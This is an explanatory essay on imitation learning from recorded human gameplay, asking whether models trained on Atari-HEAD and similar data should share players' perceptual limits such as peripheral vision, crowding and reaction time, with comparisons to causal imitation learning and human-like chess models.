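# Should models that imitate human play share human perceptual limits?

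## What the player sees and what the model is given

Imitation learning trains a model to act as people did, using records of their actions. Engineers have used it to steer cars, fly stunts with model helicopters and play video games. For a game, the record usually holds the screen images and the player's button presses, and the model receives every image whole. The player had the same images on screen but took in much less of them. People see sharply only near where they are looking, attend to a few things at a time, respond with a delay and forget. These are the player's perceptual limits. Whether the model should share them depends partly on what it is for.

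In the Atari game Freeway, the player moves a chicken across several lanes of traffic. In *Atari-HEAD*, the paper that introduced the main set of Atari recordings with eye tracking, Zhang, Walshe and colleagues (2019) show a frame in which the player is looking at a red car. A pink car hits the chicken 205 milliseconds later. They attribute the collision to attention, saying the game moved too fast for the player to look at the pink car and respond. A neural network trained on the same frame receives both cars in equal detail, along with a label for the player's action. Nothing in the input indicates that the player may have missed the pink car.

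### Learning from images and actions

*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) divides the field into two families. Behaviour cloning learns to map the recorded situation directly to the action. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward the person was pursuing, then searches for actions that earn it.

Behaviour cloning treats imitation as a labelling problem, with each screen image as an example and the player's action as its label. An Atari joystick allows 18 actions, counting combinations such as "up and fire", and the model gives each of them a probability. Training adjusts the model to lower the cross-entropy loss, which Krauss and Yairi (2026), in *Estimating Central, Peripheral, and Temporal Visual Contributions to Human Decision Making*, write in essentially this form:

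$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(a_i \mid x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the model's input at moment $i$, $a_i$ is the action the player took, and $N$ is the number of moments. If the model gave the player's action a probability of 0.9, the penalty for that moment is about 0.1; at a probability of 0.1, it is about 2.3. Training produces a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The researcher decides what $x_i$ contains, and the formula has no term for what the player perceived.

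That choice matters because the state of the game differs from an observation of it. The state is the full set of facts that determine what can happen next, such as the position and speed of every car. An observation is the part of the state that reaches some observer. Even the whole screen is only an observation, since a single frame of a bullet in flight does not show which way the bullet is going. For this reason, *AGIL* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2018), an early system that combined gaze with imitation, takes four consecutive frames at once.

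The demonstrator and the learner often observe the same state differently. Osa and colleagues give the example of a person who walks around an obstacle that a robot's sensors miss. The robot then learns to make the same detour even when there is no obstacle. In Atari the mismatch is mostly the reverse, since the model's input contains things that the player overlooked.

A little probability shows what happens then. Call what the player perceived $h$. The player chose the action on the basis of $h$, but the model has to predict it from $x$. With enough data, the loss is lowest when

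$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_h P(a \mid h)\,P(h \mid x)$$

so the model averages over everything the player might have perceived when that image was on the screen. Suppose that six players in ten notice the pink car and wait, while the other four step forward. The best-fitting model gives waiting a probability of 0.6 and stepping forward 0.4. If it then always takes its likeliest action, it waits every time, and avoids a collision that four players in ten would have had. It plays better than the people it copied and no longer behaves quite like them.

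### What a person takes in

The fovea, the small central region of the retina where detail is sharpest, covers the middle one to two degrees of vision, roughly the width of a finger at arm's length. Vater, Wolfe and Rosenholtz (2022), in *Peripheral vision in real-world tasks*, put the fovea at 1% or less of the retina's surface, yet it accounts for half of the visual cortex. Peripheral vision is what people see away from the point of gaze. Vater and colleagues start it beyond the central four to five degrees, while Krauss and Yairi start it about six degrees out. People see fine detail and colour less well farther from the point of gaze, but peripheral vision is still good enough for following several moving objects at once or grasping the gist of a scene.

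Peripheral vision's best-known weakness is crowding, in which an object that is easy to recognise alone becomes hard to recognise when other objects stand close to it. Crowding is different from blur. In *Crowding changes appearance systematically in peripheral, amblyopic, and developing vision*, Kalpadakis-Smith, Tailor and colleagues (2022) found that neighbouring shapes changed what a target shape looked like. They asked adults to match the orientation of a target in their peripheral vision. When the neighbours pointed 30 degrees away from the target, people tended to report an angle in between. When the neighbours pointed 90 degrees away, people sometimes reported the neighbours' angle instead.

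People can also attend to something without looking at it, which is called covert attention. Naber, Savva and colleagues (2026), in *Imaging the spatiotemporal dynamics of covert attention with a pupillometric probing paradigm*, tracked it by flashing spots on a screen and measuring how much the pupil shrank, since the pupil responds more strongly to a flash at an attended place. Attention moved more than 10 degrees while the eyes moved less than 0.3 degrees, and it arrived about 280 milliseconds after the cue. Ordinary gaze recordings don't include such flashes, and *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 2* describes every way of measuring covert attention with an eye tracker as indirect. Researchers also disagree about how much people rely on covert attention. *Covert-attention shifting superseded* instead explains simple visual search through eye movements and the limits of early vision.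 In the Freeway frame, then, the gaze point alone cannot establish that the player was unaware of the pink car.

Reaction time complicates the example further. Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015), in *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, had 1,469 adults press a button as soon as a bull's-eye appeared. The average was 231 milliseconds, or 213 after subtracting delays in the equipment, and that task involved no choice between actions. For game play, Zhang and colleagues give 250 to 300 milliseconds. The pink car needed only 205. A player who first noticed it in that frame would probably have been too late even while looking straight at it, so inattention may not be the whole explanation. (In the recordings themselves this delay matters much less, because the game waits for the player to press a key.)

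Because of visual memory, a player knows about things on the screen that they looked at a moment ago and can no longer see clearly. In the model of search in *Covert-attention shifting superseded*, an object's features stay in a perceptual store for some time after the eyes have moved on. Krauss and Yairi cite work by Fairhall and colleagues in which people reported little difficulty in combining visual information over two to three seconds.

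### The screen measured in degrees

Visual angle, which measures the size of an object's image on the retina, provides a common unit for comparing the player's view with the model's input. An object of width $w$ at distance $d$ spans $2\arctan(w/2d)$. The screen in the Atari-HEAD recordings was 64.6 cm wide and 40.0 cm high and stood 78.7 cm from the player's eyes, so it spanned 44.6 by 28.5 degrees, or about 1,270 square degrees. At any instant, the player's sharpest vision covered a disc two degrees across, with an area of 3.1 square degrees, or about 0.25% of the screen.

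The standard model input is a greyscale image of 84 by 84 pixels. Stretched over the same screen, each pixel is 0.53 degrees wide and 0.34 degrees high, so the central two degrees of the player's vision cover about 17 of the 7,056 pixels. In *Resolution limit of the eye*, Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk (2025) slid a display back and forth on rails to find the finest black-and-white pattern that people could detect. The limit was 94 pixels per degree at the centre of gaze and 2.3 times lower at 10 degrees out. At 20 degrees, the median observer's limit was still 22 pixels per degree. The model's input is far coarser, with 1.9 pixels per degree horizontally and 2.9 vertically.

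Estimates of the decline vary with the task. *Exogeneous Spatial Cueing beyond the Near Periphery* estimates that resolution 20 degrees from the centre of gaze is only a tenth of its central value. That would reduce the 94 pixels per degree at the centre to about nine, more than three times the model's resolution both horizontally and vertically. When the player looks at the middle of the screen, the corners are about 26 degrees away. So for most of the screen, most of the time, the player's eyes could resolve more detail than the model's input contains.

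Crowding is a much tighter limit. Kalpadakis-Smith and colleagues measured crowding and acuity in the same ten adults by asking them which way a small slotted disc was facing. The disc appeared above the point of gaze, either alone or surrounded by four other shapes.

| Distance from gaze | Narrowest slot seen when the disc was alone | Centre-to-centre spacing needed among other shapes | That spacing in model pixels (across) |
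|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5° | 0.04° | 0.82° | 1.5 |
| 5° | 0.06° | 1.88° | 3.5 |
| 10° | 0.12° | 3.81° | 7.2 |
| 15° | 0.19° | 6.83° | 12.9 |

The disc was five times as wide as its slot, so at 10 degrees from the gaze, people could read a lone disc about 0.6 degrees wide, which is roughly one pixel of the model's input. When other shapes surrounded the disc, they needed almost four degrees between centres to read it. *Pooling of continuous features provides a unifying account of crowding* similarly notes that if acuity were the only limit, a person could read a whole page of 12-point text without moving their eyes.

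*The Bouma law accounts for crowding in 50 observers* (Kurzawski, Burchell and colleagues, 2023) confirmed that the spacing grows linearly with distance from the gaze, but its exact size is less certain. The usual rule of thumb sets it at half that distance, while Kurzawski and colleagues found about a quarter to the right of the gaze and an average of 0.30 across five modern studies. Crowding was also worse above the gaze than below it, and worse along the vertical than along the horizontal. The figures in the table are therefore probably somewhat high for a game screen as a whole. Even a quarter would mean 2.5 degrees of spacing at 10 degrees from the gaze, or nearly five model pixels.

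How much this affects a player depends on the game. Crowding weakens when the neighbours look different from the target, and it does not affect an object with empty space around it. From the corner of the eye, a player may recognise a single enemy on a black background but not one of a dozen similar enemies in a cluster. Crowding also impairs recognition more than detection, so a player may know that something is there without knowing what it is.

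The usual model input is poorer than human vision in some respects and richer in others. It has less detail than the player's eyes could resolve over most of the screen, and no colour, so the red car and the pink car differ only in brightness. It also includes less of the past. Four frames cover about a fifth of a second at 20 frames a second, although some of Krauss and Yairi's networks also receive earlier moments going back 2.25 seconds. However, the model receives every object equally clearly wherever it is on the screen. Neighbouring objects do not merge unless they are close enough to share pixels, and the model does not lose much of the scene to limited attention before processing begins. Foveating the image, which means blurring it away from the gaze, imitates the loss of acuity but not crowding or limited attention, which account for most of the difference.

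### What the model is for

A model of human play can serve at least three aims, which call for different inputs. If the aim is to score well, information about a car the player missed is useful, and there is no obvious reason to hide it from the model. If the aim is to predict people, the model is judged on fidelity, meaning how closely it matches the person's behavior, including their mistakes and what they would do in new situations, so it matters whether the player could have noticed the car.

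Improving a model's score does not guarantee that it imitates the player more faithfully, or the reverse. Zhang and colleagues used the Atari-HEAD data to compare plain behaviour cloning with a version that also used predicted gaze. They measured each model's game score and its action-match accuracy, the share of recorded moments at which the model's top choice is the action the person took. In Breakout, a 1% gain in accuracy came with a 1,138% gain in score. In Space Invaders, a 9% gain in accuracy came with a gain of less than half a percent in score. Action-match accuracy is only a partial test of fidelity, because it checks the model on situations the player reached, not on those the model reaches when it plays.

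Inverse reinforcement learning aims to learn what people want, assuming that they acted more or less optimally for some reward. Osa and colleagues point out that people can only act optimally given what they observe. If the algorithm assumes that the Freeway player saw the pink car, the collision counts as evidence that the player did not mind being hit. To avoid that mistake, the algorithm needs some account of what the player perceived. The system that later acts on the inferred reward does not need the player's perceptual limits and could well use the whole screen.

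There are three main positions on what to give the model. The simplest is to use a full-screen model, which receives the whole screen and learns in training which parts of it predict the player's actions. The opposite is to restrict the input to what the player could have perceived, so that the model cannot act on anything hidden from the player. The position in between is to supply the whole screen but use gaze during training to steer the model towards what the player was looking at, as in *GABRIL* (2025) and *Neurosymbolic Imitation Learning with Human Guidance* (2026).

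## The Atari-HEAD recordings and what they can measure

Testing these positions requires recordings of both what players did and where they were looking at the time. Atari-HEAD has both, but Zhang and colleagues wanted play good enough to train models on, and some of the choices they made to get it also relaxed the players' perceptual limits.

### What the recordings contain

Zhang and colleagues recorded four amateur players, all familiar with the games, playing 20 Atari games for a total of 117 hours. The games include Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in play, and Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player must solve a maze. Each trial lasted up to 15 minutes and was followed by at least 15 minutes of rest. For each game, one player also kept playing until the game ended or two hours had passed. The recordings contain about 7.9 million actions and 329 million usable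 gaze samples, or roughly 41 samples per action.

The eye tracker measured gaze 1,000 times a second. The researchers calibrated it on 16 points before each trial and checked the same points afterwards. Across 471 trials, the average error at the end of a trial was 0.40 degrees, or about one pixel of the standard model input. That is accurate enough to tell which object a player was looking at, unless two objects were almost touching.

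For each frame of the game, Zhang and colleagues provide:

- the game image;
- the player's action, as one of the 18 joystick actions;
- the decision time, meaning the milliseconds that passed before the player acted;
- every gaze position during the frame, as a pair of screen coordinates;
- the reward from the game and, for most trials, the running score.

Each trial also lists the player's ID code, the tracking error and the game's speed while a key was down. Another field gives the percentage of frames with fewer than ten gaze samples, usually because the player blinked. None of these fields records what the player noticed, so researchers have to infer covert attention and anything the player saw in peripheral vision.

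### A game that waits for the player

In Atari-HEAD, the game stops at every frame until the player presses a key. If the player holds a key down, the game runs continuously at 20 frames a second instead of the normal 60. Zhang and colleagues call this semi-frame-by-frame play and illustrate their reasons for it with three examples.

In one game of Breakout at normal speed, the ball was falling to the left of the paddle, and the player should have moved left at once. The player pressed left 287 milliseconds later, after the game had advanced 17 frames, and lost a life. The recording therefore paired "left" with the wrong image. Behaviour cloning treats such pairs as correct, so a model would learn to move left when it should do something else.

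The Freeway collision with the pink car also happened at 60 frames a second, so the 205 milliseconds before it cover about 12 frames. At 20 frames a second, those frames would have lasted about 600 milliseconds, long enough to look at the car and respond, and the player could also have stopped the game. So the paper's clearest example of a player missing something comes from a style of play the researchers set out to avoid.

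The last example comes from Frostbite, and this time the game waited for the player to act. In a simple situation, the player looked at one place and acted after 217 milliseconds. In a complicated one, the player made a series of eye movements and took 1,158 milliseconds to act. At normal speed, the game would have advanced 69 frames in that time. Zhang and colleagues argue that an algorithm can learn from eye movements only if the recording includes all the relevant ones, and that pausing gives the player time to make them. They add that pausing makes play less tiring, which reduces blinking.

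The players' scores suggest that the extra time helped. In Breakout they averaged 440 points in 15-minute trials, while Mnih and colleagues earlier reported 32 for people playing at 60 frames a second. In Montezuma's Revenge the averages were 38,715 and 4,367. A 15-minute trial at 20 frames a second covers at most 18,000 frames, or five minutes of normal play, so long sessions don't explain these averages. But the studies used different people, and the display and difficulty settings may have differed, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from the slower game. In Freeway, where the community world record is 34, the average rose only from 29.6 to 31.1. In eight other games, players matched or beat the community record, but only in the sessions that could last up to two hours.

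Extra time relaxes some perceptual limits more than others. Slow reactions matter much less. Divided attention is less of a problem because the player can check several places before acting, and memory is under less strain because a paused image stays on the screen. Acuity and crowding don't change at any given instant, but a player with enough time can get around both by looking directly at each object in turn.

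Judging by the totals, players rarely used the pause. At a steady 20 frames a second, 7.9 million frames would take 110 hours, and the recordings last 117. The 117 hours probably include the pauses, since 471 trials of 15 minutes come to 118 hours. If so, the game stood still for about seven hours, or 6% of the time. If every wait had been as long as the short decision in Frostbite, players would have paused on about 2% of frames. Atari-HEAD is therefore mostly slow continuous play, though the pauses may well come at the moments that matter most.

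This weakens Zhang and colleagues' claim that the method ensures a match between image and action at every step. The claim is true when the player stops and then chooses. But while a key is down, a player who sees a reason to let go still needs 250 to 300 milliseconds to do so, which is five or six frames at this speed instead of 15 to 18 at normal speed. *Deriving Decision-Relevant Visual Features from Human Gameplay for Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which also uses the recordings, describes the slower play more cautiously as "mitigating" the mismatch. A researcher could use the decision times to separate the two cases, since the player probably stopped to think on any frame that lasted much longer than 50 milliseconds.

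A full-screen model therefore has less of an advantage over these players than over people playing at normal speed. For the same reason, estimates of human perceptual limits based on Atari-HEAD would probably be too loose for ordinary play.

### Few players, many similar frames

Krauss and Yairi note that four people took part, but each game has recordings from only one to three of them. When a game has only one player, researchers cannot tell a general human limit from a personal habit, or test the model on a player it was not trained on. Krauss and Yairi trained models of individual players for only two games, Demon Attack and Space Invaders, and did not treat the differences they found as real differences between players.

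Most studies pool the players instead, which can produce behaviour that none of them showed. Suppose one player always passes an obstacle on the left and another always on the right. A model whose input doesn't identify the player will give each side a probability of one half and so resemble a hesitant person, although neither player hesitated.

The 7.9 million actions amount to far fewer separate decisions. A player who holds a key down for two seconds produces 40 identical labels attached to 40 nearly identical images. If a researcher shuffles the frames before dividing them into training and test sets, near-copies of the test frames end up in the training set and inflate the model's test score. Zhang and colleagues advise dividing the data before shuffling. Krauss and Yairi kept blocks of 50 consecutive frames together, which keeps most near-copies out of the training set, but their test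 blocks still come from the same players as the training data.

### How other recordings compare

Other researchers have recorded many more people playing, usually without tracking their eyes. *The Atari Grand Challenge Dataset* (Kurin, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) describes about 45 hours of play across five games, recorded through a website at the full 60 frames a second. Skill varied widely, with final scores in Ms. Pac-Man ranging from 10 to 29,311. These players faced every limit that Atari-HEAD relaxes, so the recordings are closer to ordinary play in that respect.

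Recordings of real-time play are also harder to learn from. Four consecutive frames at 60 frames a second cover only 67 milliseconds, but the player was responding to something that appeared 250 to 300 milliseconds earlier. A model with the usual four-frame input therefore never receives the image that prompted the action. It would need a longer history of frames to imitate the player's delay, regardless of how a researcher chose to model the player's vision.

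Gerstgrasser, Trivedi and Parkes also recruited players online for *CrowdPlay*. The resulting *CrowdPlay Atari Dataset*, from the Farama Foundation, has over 300 hours of play, including games between two people and games in which players followed instructions to behave in a particular way. Its documentation, *Using the CrowdPlay Dataset Engine*, describes game images, scores, how each player was recruited and the contents of the game's memory at every frame, but no gaze data. The memory contents could help in studying perception, because they can give the exact positions of objects that researchers would otherwise have to find in the image.

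Newer recordings with gaze are smaller than Atari-HEAD. *GABRIL* recorded 1,160 minutes (about 19 hours) of people playing 15 Atari games without pauses. The screen updated 10 to 20 times a second, depending on what the player found comfortable, and each update advanced the game by four frames, so the game ran at 40 to 80 frames a second, close to normal speed. But the researchers discarded any episode in which the player was distracted or played poorly. That makes sense for training a strong player, but it removes many of the lapses that a faithful model would have to reproduce.

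*GABRIL* used new recordings because behaviour cloning had performed badly in its tests on Atari-HEAD. It suggests that the Atari-HEAD players may not have been good enough. The players' scores make that explanation doubtful, and so do the published results of behaviour cloning. Of the eleven games in both collections, the models trained on Atari-HEAD scored higher in six, including Freeway, Frostbite and Road Runner, and the models trained on the new recordings scored higher in five. The networks and game settings differed, so this is a rough comparison, but it doesn't show that either set of players was worse to learn from.

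The *Atari Games Challenge Pilot Dataset*, which the IT University of Copenhagen released in November 2025, has more people than Atari-HEAD but much less play from each. Nineteen participants each completed a tutorial and three games while researchers recorded their gaze, pupil size and brain activity, along with the game's memory. The dataset is meant for studying how players experience difficulty. Its larger group also makes it better suited than Atari-HEAD to measuring how much players differ, but a tutorial and three games are very little data for training a model of any one person.

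All of these are much smaller than the newest collections for imitation learning. *AceAction-5M* (2026), for example, pairs about 5,180 hours of 3D gameplay with keyboard and mouse actions, 44 times the length of Atari-HEAD.

### Why accuracy and game score disagree

Researchers usually judge a model trained on Atari-HEAD by its action-match accuracy and its game score, for which the model plays the game itself. These are the results for five games from Zhang and colleagues' comparison of behaviour cloning with and without a predicted gaze map:

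| Game | Share of commonest action | Accuracy without gaze | Accuracy with gaze | Score without gaze | Score with gaze | Players' average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 80.0% | 80.7% | 81.6% | 1.3 | 16.1 | 440 |
| Space Invaders | 28.5% | 42.1% | 50.5% | 247 | 248 | 3,527 |
| Enduro | 40.6% | 42.6% | 47.3% | 418 | 395 | 336 |
| Freeway | 78.1% | 95.9% | 96.3% | 30.1 | 30.2 | 31.1 |
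| Montezuma's Revenge | 25.7% | 86.6% | 88.8% | 970 | 1,980 | 38,715 |

In Enduro, a driving game, accuracy rose but the score fell. The 1,138% gain in Breakout started from a very low score. The plain model scored 1.3 points and the model with gaze scored 16.1, still under 4% of the players' average. Breakout still shows how accuracy can miss what matters for the score. The players took the same action on 80% of frames, so a model that always took that action would be right 80% of the time, and the plain model was barely more accurate than that. The score depends on the few moments when the paddle has to be under the ball, but accuracy counts every frame equally.

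Some of the improvement in Breakout may have come from information about motion rather than gaze. The plain model received a single still image, while the network that predicted the gaze map received four consecutive frames, so the map could convey motion as well as where a person would look.

Montezuma's Revenge shows another reason for the gap. The plain model matched the players on 87% of frames but earned 2.5% of their average score. When the model plays, one mistake can take it somewhere the players never went, where it has no examples to follow and is likely to make more mistakes.

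The tests also treat the model's output differently. Accuracy depends only on the model's top choice, so a probability of 51% counts the same as 99%. During play, the model in these experiments picked its actions at random, with likelier actions picked more often, so its confidence mattered a great deal. This may help explain why Zhang and colleagues found that dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) raised accuracy but lowered scores. They leave the question open and do not explain why higher accuracy in Space Invaders brought almost no extra points. The extra matches with the human players' actions may have come at moments when the choice of action made little difference. Both models also played badly. For comparison, Kurin and colleagues got 156 points in the same game from an agent that chose its actions at random.

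Neither accuracy nor cross-entropy loss establishes fidelity. In the earlier example, six players in ten wait for a car and four step forward. A model that always waits matches the players 60% of the time, while one that steps forward in four cases out of ten, as people do, matches them only 52% of the time ($0.6^2 + 0.4^2$). Accuracy is therefore higher for the model that never makes the human mistake. Cross-entropy loss, measured on recordings not used in training, ranks the models the other way round, because a lower loss is better. The loss is about 0.67 for a model that gives the two actions probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and about 1.85 for one that gives waiting a probability of 0.99. Cross-entropy loss is thus a better guide to fidelity, although it too covers only the situations that the players reached.

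A similar score is also weak evidence, since a model can earn the same points by playing differently. The comparison with people is uneven too. In Enduro, both models outscored the players, but they could play for up to 108,000 frames, while the players had at most 18,000 in a 15-minute trial.

Freeway is the most favourable case, with 96% accuracy and a score within about a point of the players' average. Yet the remaining 4% would come to about 720 frames in a full trial, enough to include every collision. A model could reach both figures while avoiding cars that people fail to notice and running into ones that people see. To check for this, a researcher would have to let people and the model play from the same starting points and compare where each gets hit. The Atari software makes this possible, because games started from the same random seed respond identically to the same actions. Both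 would also have to play at a fixed speed, because people who can stop the game will avoid collisions they would not avoid at 60 frames a second.

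## The case for giving the model the whole screen

A player's perceptual limits affect the recorded actions. If players often miss cars far from where they are looking, the recordings contain many frames in which such a car approaches and the player steps forward anyway. A model that receives the whole screen can learn a policy in which these cars have little effect on the action, so it can reproduce the pattern without blurred vision.

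What the player perceives depends on what the screen has shown so far and on some randomness in where the player's eyes and attention were. A model that receives the whole screen history can therefore represent the player's policy, including the player's lapses.

### Extra inputs cannot raise the lowest possible loss

Let $A$ be the player's action, $S$ the screen history and $f(S)$ any reduced version of it, such as a crop or a blurred copy. For a model with input $X$ that gives actions the probabilities $q$, the expected cross-entropy loss splits into two parts:

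$$\mathbb{E}[-\log q(A \mid X)] = H(A \mid X) + \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot \mid X)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid X)\big)\big]$$

The first part, the conditional entropy, is the uncertainty that remains about the action when only $X$ is known. The second part measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones, and is zero when they match. Training can reduce only the second part, so $H(A \mid X)$ is the lowest loss that any model with that input can reach.

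Comparing the two inputs then takes one line:

$$H(A \mid S) = H(A \mid S, f(S)) \le H(A \mid f(S))$$

The equality holds because $f(S)$ adds nothing for a model that already has $S$. The inequality holds because, on average, extra information cannot increase uncertainty. The difference between the two sides is how much the discarded part of the screen would have helped predict the action. Discarding that part raises the lowest possible loss unless it makes no difference to the prediction. Likewise, the best achievable accuracy never falls when a researcher adds an input.

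For example, suppose that Freeway players wait whenever they notice a dangerous car and otherwise step forward. They usually look near the chicken, so they notice 90% of the dangerous cars close to it but only 30% of those farther away. One model receives the whole screen, and another receives only the area around the chicken. With enough data, they learn these policies:

| Situation | Share of frames | Players wait | Full-screen model waits | Cropped model waits |
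|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dangerous car | 50% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Dangerous car near the chicken | 25% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Dangerous car far from the chicken | 25% | 30% | 30% | 10% |

The full-screen model has a lower loss than the cropped model (0.234 versus 0.325). It has learned the human blind spot even though it can see distant cars, and it steps in front of them seven times in ten when it samples its actions from its predicted probabilities. The cropped model cannot distinguish a distant car from an empty road, so it gives stepping forward the same, wrong probability in both cases.

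### Recorded gaze can still help

The crop in this example stays around the chicken, but a foveated image follows the player's actual gaze, so its sharp region shows where the player was looking, which the screen alone does not. Different people can look at different places on the same screen, and one person may look at different places on different occasions. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a network to predict a probability for each gaze position. The correlation between its predictions and the actual gaze maps ranged from 0.45 in Ms. Pac-Man to 0.70 in Enduro. A better network might predict gaze more accurately, but some of the variation probably can't be predicted from the screen.

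Suppose that the Freeway players notice a distant car exactly when they are looking at its lane. Adding the recorded gaze to the full screen then removes all uncertainty about their response to distant cars, and the lowest possible loss falls from 0.234 to 0.081. The inequality guarantees that the full screen plus the recorded gaze is at least as good an input as either the full screen alone or the foveated screen. It doesn't rank those two against each other, because each contains information that the other lacks.

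Krauss and Yairi made this addition in all 20 Atari-HEAD games. Recorded gaze raised accuracy in 18 games when the networks received only the current moment, and in 15 when they also received earlier ones. The effect was small. In the median game, removing gaze reduced the network's advantage over always choosing the most common action by between 2% and 3%. In the games without a gain, adding gaze lowered accuracy, which would not happen with unlimited data and perfect training. Krauss and Yairi suggest that their training settings, which were the same for every game, did not suit all of them.

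A model that plays by itself has no recorded gaze to use. It can receive a gaze map predicted from the screen, but the map adds no information. Even so, Zhang and colleagues found that predicted maps raised accuracy in every game, by 7% on average and by 19% in Alien and Name This Game, where many relevant objects appear at once. Some of this gain may come from the extra frames the gaze network received. The rest suggests that the plain model was still well above its lowest possible loss, and that gaze recordings helped the model with maps learn which objects mattered. This supports using gaze in training but doesn't justify hiding part of the screen.

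### What the argument assumes

The inequality concerns the best possible model, so it assumes ample data and a network flexible enough to represent the player's policy. If players wait for distant cars 30% of the time, an estimate of that rate has a standard error of about five percentage points with 100 independent examples and about 14 with ten. Atari-HEAD has roughly 400,000 frames per game, but many are near-copies, and a network also has to learn which of the many things on the screen affected the player's choice. When data are scarce, a filter that removes irrelevant objects could lower the loss that training reaches, even though it cannot lower the theoretical minimum.

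The model also needs enough history. A player who doesn't notice a car for one second doesn't notice it in any of that second's 20 frames. If a model gives waiting a probability of 0.3 and chooses independently in each frame, it will step forward in all 20 frames less than one time in a thousand ($0.7^{20} \approx 0.0008$). It matches the players' probabilities in each frame but almost never reproduces the lapse. To reproduce it, the model has to consider its own recent actions, because having just stepped forward is evidence that the player has not noticed the car.

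*Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning* (Yue, Salia and colleagues, 2026) found that a model that plays 3D video games behaved more like a person when its input included past actions, because it learned to keep an action going for several frames before switching. Past actions can also become a shortcut, since a model may repeat the last one and ignore the screen.

### When the model lacks something the person used

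Restricting the input also carries a risk, which researchers have studied mainly in driving. In *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022) consider a model that learns to drive from drone videos of a highway. The videos show each car's speed and position but not its tail lights, which the drivers use.

They reduce the problem to a simple case in which the traffic situation $Z$ and the tail light $L$ are each 0 or 1, with equal probability and independently of each other. The right action is to accelerate when $Z$ and $L$ are equal and to brake when they differ. This rule is artificial, but it makes the arithmetic easy. The driver sees both $Z$ and $L$ and always acts correctly, earning a reward of 1 each time.

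The model receives only $Z$. For every value of $Z$, the driver accelerated in half of the recorded cases, so the best-fitting model accelerates at random with probability 0.5. Its loss is 0.69, the lowest possible with that input, and it reproduces the recorded proportions exactly. But it acts correctly only half of the time, so its average reward is 0.5. More data of the same kind would not help, but adding the tail light to the input would bring the loss to zero and the average reward to 1.

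Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim also prove when a model is guaranteed to match the demonstrator's results. Their test uses a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. It removes the arrows that lead out of the action, then checks whether some set of the model's inputs blocks every remaining connection between the action and the result. This means that nothing hidden from the model may influence both what the person did and how well it turned out, unless the model's inputs account for that influence. The tail light fails the test because it affects both the driver's action and whether that action is right. If it affected only the driver's action, speed and position would be enough.

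By this test, a full-screen model doesn't need gaze data, because where players look affects the game only through their actions. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a similar guarantee that, in tasks with many successive actions, behaviour cloning matches the expert's performance when nothing hidden influences both the actions and the outcome. So a full-screen model can in principle match the players' scores without gaze data, as long as its input includes everything in the game that they acted on.

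The usual Atari input falls somewhat short of this, since it leaves out colour and most earlier frames. How much that matters depends on the situation. In *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations*, Jamshidi, Akbari and Kiyavash (2023) give the example of a model that learns to drive without knowing the speed limit. It learns an average of the speeds people drove under different limits, which may be dangerous on a winding road. In heavy traffic, however, the limit doesn't affect how fast people drive, so the model can match them. Similarly, a greyscale image does no harm in Freeway if players avoid cars of every colour.

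A model may even need information that the person never perceived. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) describes a driver who looks straight ahead and reacts to the horns of cars behind and to the side. The model has no microphone, but with cameras facing forward, backward and to the side, it can infer when a horn would sound and match the driver perfectly. Without the side cameras, its average reward falls from 1 to 0.5. Restricting the model to the driver's field of view would remove the information it uses in place of hearing.

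Extra inputs can still do harm. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) describes a simulated robot that has to learn its way through a maze without the expert's information about which way its body is facing. It has a compass, but wind disturbs the reading and also affects the robot's movement. During training, the compass helps to predict the expert's turns, so it lowers the prediction loss on the recordings, as the inequality guarantees. But when the wind changes, the same compass readings steer the robot into walls.

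### Evidence from chess

Chess is the largest test of whether a model can learn human errors without built-in limits. The Maia models predict the move a person will make, given the whole board and the players' ratings. The first version used a separate network for each range of ratings, and Maia-2 combined them into one. *Matilda* (2026) reports that a similar network predicts human moves in Go.

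*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that Maia-3 predicts 57.1% of moves correctly, compared with 51.6% for the original Maia and 52.0% for Maia-2 on the same test positions. These figures are better than they look. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) points out that even the same player will not always choose the same move in the same position, so no model could come close to 100%.

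Some of the improvement came from giving the models more information. In a small version of Maia-3, adding the seven previous positions raised accuracy from 54.0% to 55.4%, mostly by improving predictions for weaker players. Adding 31 positions did no better than adding seven. *Otter* (Kumar S, 2026) reported larger gains. Adding the last 20 moves to a model that received only the board raised accuracy by 5.2 percentage points, and adding the time left on the clock raised it by another 2.4.

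The most direct evidence about errors comes from Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*. They trained two nearly identical models on 1.8 billion positions and gave only one of them the clock times. They then looked at positions in which players had less than 5% of their starting time left:

| | Share of moves that were blunders |
|---|---|
| People | 11.6% |
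| Model with the clock | 11.4% |
| Same model, given false times that suggested no hurry | 9.0% |
| Model without the clock | 9.5% |

The model with the clock blundered almost exactly as often as people did, although nobody had limited how far it could calculate or how much of the board it received. The model without the clock played too well under time pressure because it lacked information the players had about how much time was left. Giving the model more information therefore made its play both more human and weaker. The matching rate shows that a model with a full view of the board can learn how often people go wrong, though it doesn't establish that the model made the same blunders in the same positions.

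But chess is a weak test of perceptual limits. The board has only 64 squares and stays still until someone moves, so a player with time can look at every piece in turn. Many errors probably come from failing to work out a move's consequences rather than from overlooking a piece. Fast games come closer to Atari, but even in severe time trouble people took 1.2 seconds per move on average. That is about as long as the Frostbite player spent looking around a paused screen, and nearly six times as long as the pink car took to reach the chicken. The chess records also contain no gaze data, so researchers cannot tell whether a player overlooked a piece or saw it and misjudged it.

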